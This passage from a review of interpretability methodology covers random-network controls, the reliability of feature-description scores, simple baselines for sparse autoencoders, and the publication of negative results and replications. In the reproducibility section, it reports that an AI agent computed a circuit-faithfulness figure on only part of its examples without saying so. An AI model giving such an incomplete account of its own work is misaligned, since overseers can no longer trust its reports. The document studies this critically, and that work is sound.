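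In the real experiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a large margin, but none was distinguishable from the random copies. When the team then probed for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the middle layers did beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat guessing.

With 20 random copies, the test can't produce a p-value below 0.048, however good the trained network is. A Bonferroni correction for testing 12 layers would require at least 239 copies before any layer could pass. The part-of-speech result therefore couldn't have survived the kind of correction whose absence led to apparent brain activity in the original dead salmon study. The failure to find sentiment might partly reflect the small number of copies, since the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

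Passing the test shows that training made the information at that layer easier for this kind of probe to read, but not that the model uses it. A layer can fail even if the trained network represents sentiment, because both networks may preserve enough about the words for a probe to do well.

The conclusion also depends on what the researchers randomise. Another experiment tested whether a small Pythia model encodes the locations of places. The team kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the model) and randomised only the layers after them. That comparison isolates what the later layers add. Randomising everything would also have removed any geography already stored in the embeddings.

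Another kind of control keeps the trained network but randomises the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and subtracted the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one. This control can lead to a different conclusion from a comparison with a random network. On one layer of ELMo, an older language model, a probe identified parts of speech about as accurately as a probe on random representations, but relied much less on memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later found that probes learned the random labels much less well from a random model than from a trained one, so accuracy on those labels depends on the network as well as the probe.

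A random-network control can also change which of two results looks more impressive. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from outside interpretability, applies this control to models that read recordings of brain activity. On one diagnostic task, a model called BIOT scored 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On another task, a model called REVE scored 0.767. But a version of BIOT with random weights scored 0.835, while versions of REVE with random weights averaged 0.574, so pretraining visibly improved only REVE's score. The BIOT comparison used a single random version, so it doesn't show how much the scores of random versions vary.

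The control is harder to design for circuits. A GPT-2 with random weights doesn't reliably choose "Mary" over "John", so it has no such behaviour to explain. Researchers can still check whether their method finds an equally faithful circuit for whatever the random network outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found several incompatible explanations even when the weights were random, and similar failures for sparse autoencoders. Researchers can also compare a discovered circuit with random circuits of the same size. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, discovered circuits had an instability score of 0.27, against 0.42 for random ones, so the search had found more structure than chance would produce.

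"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" calls passing a random-network test a very low bar. It recommends that researchers also test findings against more meaningful alternatives and report a range of plausible explanations instead of just one. The paper reviews how methods fail but does not count how many papers report a control.

### Scores for automatically written descriptions

Sparse autoencoders can produce too many features for people to inspect, so researchers often ask a language model to describe each one. The model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a description, such as "references to legal deadlines". A second language model then tests how well the description predicts where the feature will be active in other text. Researchers use the resulting scores to compare autoencoders.

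van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked whether the scores were stable enough for this. They used four types of score on autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description and the wording of the description, and compared the effects with the effect of switching to a different autoencoder design.

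The evaluation choices together accounted for more of the variation than the design did, for every score and both models. For simulation scores on Pythia, where a model predicts a feature's activity word by word, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. To measure whether a feature keeps its score, they used the intraclass correlation:

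ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. For simulation scores across random draws, the ICC was about zero in both language models, so a feature's score on one draw barely predicted its score on the next. The ten highest-scoring features on two draws overlapped about as much as two random sets of ten, which matters to anyone who picks the best-scoring features for further study. Scores were much more consistent when only the wording of the description changed, with an ICC of 0.86 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus.

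van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers who use one collection of texts and one random draw can't reliably attribute a difference in scores to the autoencoder's design. This is too strong for average scores. Errors from the random draw largely cancel out over many features if they are independent. The largest difference between designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, which is about five times the standard error when each design has 250 features. Other problems don't average out. A change of texts can shift every feature's score at once, and Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four collections. The same pair of designs also differed by almost nothing on another type of score, so even a statistically clear difference may not mean that one autoencoder is easier to understand.

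The paper recommends repeating the evaluation with several random draws and treating scores with an intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.5 as unreliable. Its reporting checklist includes the texts, the sampling method, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. The paper refers to a survey of evaluation practices in an appendix, but the appendix discusses known sources of variation without counting how many papers report them.

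### Error bars over the wrong thing

A paper with error bars can still understate its uncertainty if they cover only the variation that was easiest to measure. For example, *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compares explanation methods on a gaze task. Resampling the images gave an interval of about ±0.10 degrees, while retraining the model from different random starts gave one of about ±0.58 degrees.

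One interval over images almost led to a false finding that one method was better. With three training runs, the interval excluded zero, but a test across training runs showed no evidence of an advantage. After five runs, neither analysis showed one. More images would not have helped, because the uncertainty came from differences between training runs.

The same choice arises in other studies. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports effects for pairs of models. Many pairs share a model, so they aren't independent evidence. Resampling whole models gave intervals two to three times wider than resampling pairs, and the study uses the wider intervals throughout. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), allowing for related observations widened the main intervals by only 9% to 30% and changed none of 63 decisions about whether an interval excluded zero. The analysis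 was still worth running because nobody could have known this in advance.

Random controls also need to be repeated, because readers can't tell from one random set whether its result is typical. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares removing selected attention heads with removing the same number of random heads, and originally used a single random set. On Pythia 1B, that set gave a result of 36%. Eight more random sets averaged 8%, and none exceeded the original. On OLMo 1B, another language model, the original set was typical.

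### Papers that respond to the criticism

Some 2026 papers run the recommended checks and credit earlier criticism, but these individual cases can't show how many other papers skip the checks.

- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) responds to the finding that circuits change when researchers resample the data. It tests a new method on four samples of 1,000 prompts and reports more stable circuits with comparable faithfulness. It also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so some of the apparent instability may come from mixing several real mechanisms.
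- *Refit the Probe* (2026) follows Hewitt and Liang by training control probes on shuffled labels, with ten shuffles across three training runs. On one task, the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, while the real probes were almost perfect.
- *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist that includes at least one of the randomisation checks from Adebayo and colleagues and at least one measure of stability.

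Software may spread the practice further. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes a stability test. In the paper's studies, this test searches for each circuit in three resampled datasets and reports the average overlap. Three samples are far fewer than the 100 that Méloux and colleagues recommend, but they are enough to expose a very unstable circuit.

Random controls may already be routine in activation steering, where researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They check that a random direction of the same length has less effect. *SteerCheck* (2026) calls this the standard evidence that a direction is specific to a concept, but doesn't report how many papers include it. It also argues that the evidence is too weak, because a direction built from examples with shuffled labels can keep much of the original direction. If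 random directions are standard in steering, a single rate of random-control use for the whole field would hide large differences between methods.

A failed control can also be hard to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good saliency method should respond to a model's weights, but argues that a method can fail the random-weights test for other reasons. One popular method failed when researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, but passed when they kept that information. A count of controls would therefore also need to record how researchers ran them.

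### How do language-model reports compare?

Technical reports on new language models also usually give single figures. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 of these reports, drawn at random from 64 eligible ones. Only four reported a spread across runs or stated that the developers had done more than one training run. All four were among the 14 reports from before 2024, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the year made no difference.

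Two language models coded the reports independently, and a third settled their disagreements. No human checked the coding, but a script confirmed that each supporting quotation appeared in the report. The first two models agreed well on a group of items that included repeated runs, with kappas between 0.73 and 0.88.

The comparison is loose. Repeating the training of a large language model takes as much computing as the first run, and Türkoğlu doesn't expect every team to do it, but he asks developers to at least state when a result comes from a single run. Interpretability researchers who resample prompts can reuse the same trained model, so they usually need much less computing. Even so, the computing required can be an obstacle. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024), a paper on faster attribution methods, answered "No" to the conference checklist's question about error bars because repeating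 every experiment across its many tasks and models would have taken too much computing.

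## Did sparse autoencoder papers adopt simple baselines after 2025?

Some recent papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) compare them with prompting, finetuning or partly random autoencoders. But no one appears to have counted how many do, and a few papers already made useful comparisons in 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear whether the practice has become more common. SAE research is still the best place to look for an effect of criticism, because several teams published critiques between January and March 2025 that called for specific comparisons, and readers can check whether later papers include them.

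### What early papers offered as evidence

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, a layer's activation for each token is a list of 2,304 numbers. A typical SAE for this model has 73,728 features, each with its own direction in the space of activations. The encoder gives every feature a strength, usually zero. The decoder then adds up the directions in proportion to those strengths to rebuild the activation. In the standard version, training reduces

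loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of feature strengths

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps most features switched off. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to, usually with the kind of automatic description that van der Ben and colleagues tested.

Early papers, such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), mainly showed that people could make sense of the features. In small models, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and made it keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up related features. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who later helped build a benchmark for such methods, points out that they didn't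 compare this with simply telling the model to mention the bridge.

Some early work did include baselines. Adam Karvonen and others (2024) used SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, and beat other methods when labelled data was scarce. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues called this and two similar results promising. But they noted that each was based on a single example, that the baselines varied in rigour, and that there were surprisingly few negative results.

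### The critiques of early 2025

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested SAEs on activation steering. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in the larger Gemma-2-9B, from automatic descriptions of SAE features. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was

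score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and a zero on any rating made the whole score zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 would score 1.5, while a fluent answer that left out the concept would score nothing. A method therefore couldn't win by making the model babble about bridges.

They also tested how well each method detected a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

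| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. Researchers subtract the average activation over texts without a concept from the average over texts with it, and use the result as a direction. This method beat the SAE in 58.7% of head-to-head steering comparisons, counting ties as half a win, and prompting beat the SAE in 94.5%. But SAEs steered better than linear probes, another simple method.

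Much of the problem seems to have been picking the right feature. When Wu and colleagues chose features with labelled examples instead of relying on the descriptions, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They attribute the weak results partly to poor descriptions. However, using labelled examples gives up the SAE's main appeal, which is that it doesn't need them, and counting words did almost as well. Choosing features this way also didn't improve steering.

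Also in January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the random-network control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to almost 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then scored automatic descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

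Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word no longer had the same input each time. Description scores then fell to near chance. This helps explain how a random network can score well. A random network scrambles words without erasing them, so an SAE can still learn features for single words, which are easy to describe. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The usual score did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues recommended making random baselines routine.

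SAE researchers had compared trained and random models before. As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, Trenton Bricken and others did so with one-layer models in 2023, and description scores distinguished the two. In 2024, a team led by Karvonen found that SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their smaller language models, so the 2023 result may well have been right for the model it covered, but it didn't carry over to larger ones.

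In February 2025, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues challenged the hope that SAEs would reveal a model's own basic units (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction had captured something the smaller SAE missed, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented.

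Testing every combination of features would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted the larger SAE's features by their cosine similarity to those in the smaller SAE. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Features whose similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to be new. The rest largely repeated what the smaller SAE had, but sometimes merged several of its features into one.

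The training loss encourages such mergers. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and represent the same square with one feature. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the combined feature needs a strength of about 1.41, while the two separate features need a total of 2. The second term of the loss therefore falls even though the SAE has found nothing new.

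Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This second SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They advised researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and pick one that suits the task. This is a robustness check, so a paper could follow their advice without including a simple baseline.

The most influential critique came from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which in an earlier update had listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported on an attempt to detect prompts with harmful intent, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

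An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with a detection score of 0.999. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected these probes to handle unfamiliar prompts well, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction lost 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

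Smith and colleagues' team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. They write that their own result would not have justified this by itself, but other teams had found similar problems with steering, probing and removing knowledge from models. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, found that SAE probes rarely beat the alternatives across many datasets. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recalled being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

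### How later papers responded

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) responded directly to *AxBench*. They suspected SAEs had steered badly because researchers had chosen the wrong features, so they used human labels to choose better ones. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how often each feature was active in each post. They then matched features to the tags those features predicted best, kept the top 50 matches after some filtering, and tuned the steering strength separately for each match.

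A paper subtitled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines" reports that SAEs with features from several of the forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, with a score of around 0.6. The original SAE scores for that model were 0.19 and 0.14, depending on the layer. However, prompting was still better overall.

The SAE and LoRA scores aren't directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their new topics but took the LoRA scores from *AxBench*, which used other concepts and slightly different layers. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on the *AxBench* concepts, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than an automatic description of a feature. LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only the best-matched features. Their results are good evidence that selection matters,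 but don't establish that SAEs match LoRA on the same task.

The paper includes several of the checks that critics had asked for, such as comparisons with prompting and randomly chosen features, and confidence intervals. It also reports the rating for including the concept separately from the overall score. On that rating, the SAE features came close to prompting, so many of them did push the model towards the topic of their tag.

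In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also used random baselines, but they randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random, so training could affect only which inputs activated each feature. In a more lenient version, they let the directions change as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values.

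They report that these baselines roughly matched fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on how well descriptions predicted the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

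The lenient version is less random than it may sound. A direction of length 1 that has a similarity of exactly 0.8 with its starting point can be written as

direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × learned part

where the learned part has length 1 and can point anywhere at right angles to the start. Training can therefore give the feature a similarity of 0.6 with something the model really represents. Two random directions among 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So a good score for the lenient version doesn't show that random directions work as well as learned ones.

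The stricter versions did worse on some tests. An SAE with fixed random directions explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. It scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, while the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. But at one setting, it matched the trained SAE's score of 0.70 on detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with a concept by chance. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

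Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three popular SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. A fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three found almost none. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction while missing most of the features, though the result depends heavily on the design. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

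### Shared benchmarks and a comparison of eight papers

Shared benchmarks make it easier to compare a new SAE with earlier methods on the same tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen used AxBench, while Korznikov and colleagues used SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests from 2025. According to Smith and colleagues, SAEBench includes a test based on another team's experiment in removing knowledge from models. But a paper can use a benchmark without including a simple baseline. Researchers could compare two SAE designs on SAEBench without finding out that a partly random SAE would have scored about the same.

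There appears to be no published count of how many SAE papers use these benchmarks, or how many include prompting, linear probes or random models as baselines. All six SAE papers in Lin and Liu's audit used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, but the audit didn't cover baselines.

The table below gives selected examples, so it can't show how often papers used simple baselines. The first half lists four papers from 2023 and 2024 whose comparisons, or lack of them, later researchers singled out. The second half lists four papers from August 2025 onwards that evaluate SAEs as a method. In one of these, according to Jørgensen and Hansen, Moghis Fereidouni and others (2025) found that SAE features were more likely than individual neurons to respond to a single concept. The table includes only notable comparisons, so a paper may contain others.

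| Paper | Notable comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and others, 2023 | Language model with random weights | Description scores told the models apart |
| Karvonen and others, 2024, on chess | Chess model with random weights | SAEs found much more structure in the trained model |
| Karvonen and others, 2024, on regular expressions | Other ways to suppress the output | SAEs won when labelled data was scarce |
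| Templeton and others, 2024 | None with prompting, according to Potts | Features changed what the chatbot talked about |
| Fereidouni and others, 2025 | Individual neurons | SAE features were more specific |
| van der Ben and colleagues, 2026 | Other SAE designs, under varied test conditions | Test conditions mattered more than the design |
| Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 | SAEs with random parts | Several scores were close |
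| Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026 | Prompting, LoRA and random features | SAEs came close to LoRA but not to prompting |

Three of the four early papers made a comparison that critics would recognise as useful, so the critiques of 2025 didn't introduce the practice. But these four papers probably make early work look better than it was, because when an old paper has baselines, researchers tend to cite them.

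The later half of the table has a similar bias. Jørgensen and Hansen wrote a reply to *AxBench*, and Korznikov and colleagues cite the negative results from *AxBench* and DeepMind as part of their motivation. Researchers who join a dispute about baselines will naturally report baselines. A better test would be a paper by researchers with no stake in the dispute who use an SAE to study something else, such as how a model does arithmetic. The table has no such paper from either period.

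To do a proper count, someone could take the 138 SAE studies listed in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, sort them by date, and record which types of comparison each one makes. If half came from before the critiques and half from after, the count could reliably detect a rise from 30% to about 53% in the share of papers making a given comparison. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% as reliably would take about 93 papers from each period. The coders would also need to record what each paper claims, because prompting is a sensible baseline for controlling a chatbot but not for finding out how it stores a fact.

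### What the replies get right

One reply to the critics is that SAEs are for discovery, because they might reveal something a researcher hasn't thought to look for, which a linear probe can't do. Smith and colleagues, for example, found that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably also helped the linear probe that later outperformed the SAEs.

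This is a real advantage, but it should also be compared with a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues also found SAEs useful for spotting faulty data, then got similar results without them, for example by training a linear probe and reading the texts that activated it most strongly. Smith and colleagues think this method might have worked for them too, given more time. SAEs could still be faster or find problems that other methods miss, but researchers would have to measure that.

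Defenders also argue that early tests used SAEs badly, and the evidence partly supports them. DeepMind got better results with extra training on chat data, and Jørgensen and Hansen got better results by using labelled posts to choose features. Smith and colleagues saw promise in a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, which reduced some of the problems with merged features. However, it was one of the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the known features in the artificial data. These improvements narrow the gap on particular tasks, but SAEs still need to be compared with simple methods.

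Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train chatbots to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to understand a model, but much weaker when a paper presents SAEs as a practical way to control one, because users can already write prompts.

Potts responded differently to talk of a methodological crisis. In June 2026, he argued that interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than people in any other area of AI, but that their field is not in worse shape. Researchers in post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, have also learned that supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated test data, but they carried on without declaring a crisis. He would like interpretability to stay as introspective as it is and other areas to become more so.

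He is not an SAE advocate. He helped write *AxBench*, and in August 2024 he warned that the field was converging on SAEs without a record of empirical successes. But he considers the sudden loss of interest in 2025 just as irrational. He thinks most negative results carried little weight until influential insiders began to agree with them. This is one person's impression, but if he is right, DeepMind's decision may have changed the field more than any benchmark score did. Researchers who followed DeepMind may have dropped SAEs without becoming more careful about baselines.

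### When researchers leave the topic

The share of SAE papers with baselines could rise without any team changing its habits, if teams that seldom run baselines lose interest in SAEs first. The growing share of mechanistic papers at the main conferences can change overall rates in the same way.

The share could also fall if the more careful teams leave sparse autoencoder research first. This is realistic because teams that run strong comparisons are the first to find out when their method performs worse. Smith and colleagues ran such a comparison and then planned to move to other topics, such as how models change during finetuning.

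Some researchers have moved to closely related methods. According to Potts, Anthropic seemed to abandon SAEs in March 2025 in favour of transcoders and crosscoders. An SAE rebuilds a single activation, while a transcoder learns to imitate what one of the model's components computes. Crosscoders extend these ideas to several layers at once. Korznikov and colleagues say researchers could apply the same random baselines to these methods, but they haven't done so and don't claim their results would carry over. A count limited to papers on "sparse autoencoders" would miss this newer work, even if the work had the same omissions that critics complained about.

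Following the same teams over time, including those that switched methods, would therefore be more informative. A team that left out prompting or linear probes in 2024 but included them in 2026 would have changed its practice, whether it was evaluating an SAE or a transcoder.

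## Are negative results and replications published?

Interpretability researchers publish negative results and replications, but much of this work appears in preprints and forum posts, not at the main conferences. The known cases don't provide a publication rate for any year, so they can't show whether the practice has become more common.

### Why readers need to see the failures

Suppose that 20 teams each try the same new method for finding a fault planted in a model. The method works for one team, which publishes a paper. It fails for the other 19, which don't write up their results. Readers see only the success, although the method failed 95% of the time. Even if the paper has excellent baselines and controls, readers can't learn the failure rate from it.

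The one success may also be luck. If each team uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a useless method has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeating the successful experiment would help, because a useless method would pass again only 5% of the time.

Publishing a few of the failures helps less than one might expect. If p is the method's true success rate, a the share of successes that teams publish and b the share of failures they publish, then:

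published success rate = a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

If two of the 19 unsuccessful teams also published, readers would see one success in three tests, or 33%, when the true rate is 5%.

The formula also shows why a count of negative papers is hard to interpret. The share of negative results could rise because teams publish more of their failures (a higher b), which would be an improvement in rigour, or because their methods fail more often (a lower p), which would not.

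### A study that reported all its tests

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, February 2026) reported the outcomes of 141 hypotheses about scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. These models represent each gene as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. The hypotheses were about whether the arrangement of the genes reflects real biology, such as which genes regulate which others. Over 52 rounds, an AI system proposed the hypotheses, wrote and ran the experiments, and used the results to choose what to test next.

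The study used several controls. The weakest shuffled the numbers that represent the genes. A stricter one allowed for the fact that genes that are active together tend to sit close together whether or not one regulates the other. The strictest required a result to beat all the controls at once:

margin = observed result − highest of the controls' 95th percentiles

| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
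| Clearly negative | About 70 |
| Inconclusive | About 30 |
| At least leaning positive | About 40 |
| Positive and passed the main control | About 27 |
| Positive and passed the strictest control | Fewer than 15 |

For at least 15 hypotheses, large effects disappeared under strict controls. One measure of curvature, for example, improved predictions of which genes regulate which in all 24 tests. That result would have looked impressive if reported alone, but the improvement did not beat the controls in any of the six groups of data.

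Knowing that 141 hypotheses were tested also lets readers judge the 27 that passed. If all 141 were false, about seven would still be expected to pass a 5% threshold.

The final success rate of about 10% is weak evidence about interpretability in general. The AI system based new hypotheses on earlier results, so many of the 141 are related, and 30 were variations in method that didn't belong to a single topic. The paper describes no separate human check of the AI system's code. Its conclusion describes more than 70 hypotheses as promising ideas that failed rigorous controls, but many of them never looked promising.

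Software that runs experiments can also record every result, so researchers can report them all with little effort. But it also makes selective reporting easy, because a researcher could run 141 tests overnight and write up only the best one.

### Where failures and replications appear

The main conferences accept some critical work. The saliency-map checks by Adebayo and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, and a paper by Dan Friedman and others on misleading simplified models appeared at ICML in 2024. Both had a general lesson about a type of method. Conferences that reward novelty have less reason to accept a report that one method failed on one task. Google DeepMind's team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders as an online update. Some workshops explicitly invite negative results.

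Attempts to repeat a finding from Anthropic show how scattered the evidence can be. Anthropic's researchers added a direction representing a concept, such as "oceans", to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, according to the forum post *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the claim in open models. Outsiders can't edit Claude's activations, so they have to test the claim on other models.

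In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) got the same 20% with a small version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. But the model's performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for example by asking it to pick the concept from a list.

Another forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no successes in 400 trials on a version about 50 times as large. Its author also varied the layer and injection strength. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, since even a 1% success rate would produce at least one success in 400 trials 98% of the time. The post tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training and very large models. The result from the small Llama model counts against this, unless differences in prompts or scoring explain it.

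Read separately, the preprint suggests that the finding carries over to small models, while the second post raises doubt that it carries over to Llama at all.

Replications often have mixed results, so recording each one only as "replicated" or "failed" would lose most of what the researchers found. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Llama 3.1 to repeat Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders. They could extract features and use them to steer the model, but had reservations about the results.

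Some replications are not meant to test the original paper's findings. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had an AI research system reproduce 16 existing papers, then asked human experts and a language model to judge how well it had done. They were evaluating the system, so a failed reproduction would count as the system's failure, not as evidence against the paper.

### What happened when evaluators ran the code

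In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 mechanistic interpretability projects by running their code. People wrote ten of the projects, and AI agents produced the other 20. Half of the agents' projects tested hypotheses from established papers, and half explored open questions. An AI evaluator and three of the study's authors checked the projects against the same list of questions.

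More than 90% of the projects, or at least 28 of the 30, had at least one reproducibility failure. Even if every agent-made project failed, at least eight of the ten human-written ones did too. The standard was strict, though, because the evaluator ran three times and a failure in any run counted against the project. Many failures came from missing software packages or incompatible versions, which can stop code from running without making the paper's conclusion false. The AI agents had often fixed such errors later in their own code.

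Other failures affected the results. One agent-made project reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's output and the full model's, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had calculated its figure on only some of the examples without explaining why. The reported figure was unreliable, even though the rerun made the circuit look better.

The AI evaluator found 67 of the 87 failures that the human experts identified, and 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time when it could run the code, but only about 45% of the time, on average, when it couldn't. This is a reason to doubt AI reviews based only on a paper's text.

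Checking one project took a person 2.2 hours on average, which conference reviewers may not have. The sample can't give a failure rate for published papers, because it is small, not random and mostly the work of AI agents. It also has no earlier sample for comparison.

### Do critiques and partial results need a new home?

In a paper that appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Lan and colleagues argue that useful checks on mechanistic research have no suitable place to be published. Their opening example is the dispute between two papers over how to explain small networks that had learned group operations. The conflicting explanations both turned out to be partly right but not directly comparable. In algebra, a group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives another operation in the set. For example, the ways to shuffle five cards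 form a group.

Bilal Chughtai and others published one explanation at ICML in 2023, and Dashiell Stander and others published a conflicting one at the same conference in 2024. Wilson Wu and others (2025) reconciled the two in a common framework.

The case shows that two incompatible explanations can both pass peer review without reviewers settling which is right. It is weaker evidence that critiques have nowhere to be published, because researchers resolved the disagreement through ordinary papers within about two years. But in the meantime, a reader who saw only one of the first two papers would have had little reason to doubt it.

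The paper's examples of forum discussions support the argument better. In one comment, a researcher retested the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" using causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should work equally well if the explanation is right. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original score difference, a worse result than readers would expect from the published faithfulness score. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and someone who read only the circuit paper would not learn about them.

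Lan and colleagues use the term "meta-results" for material such as critiques, replications, small negative results and unfinished experiments that don't fit into a paper. Researchers share them in blog posts, chat servers and private messages, where others may never find them. Checking someone else's work also brings little prestige, so researchers under pressure to publish something new have little reason to do it.

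These claims are plausible, but the paper supports them with examples rather than counts of unseen critiques or abandoned replications. It acknowledges that outlets already exist for reproductions and negative results, including the *Journal of Interesting Negative Results*, but argues that these outlets don't keep a community discussing and rechecking the work.

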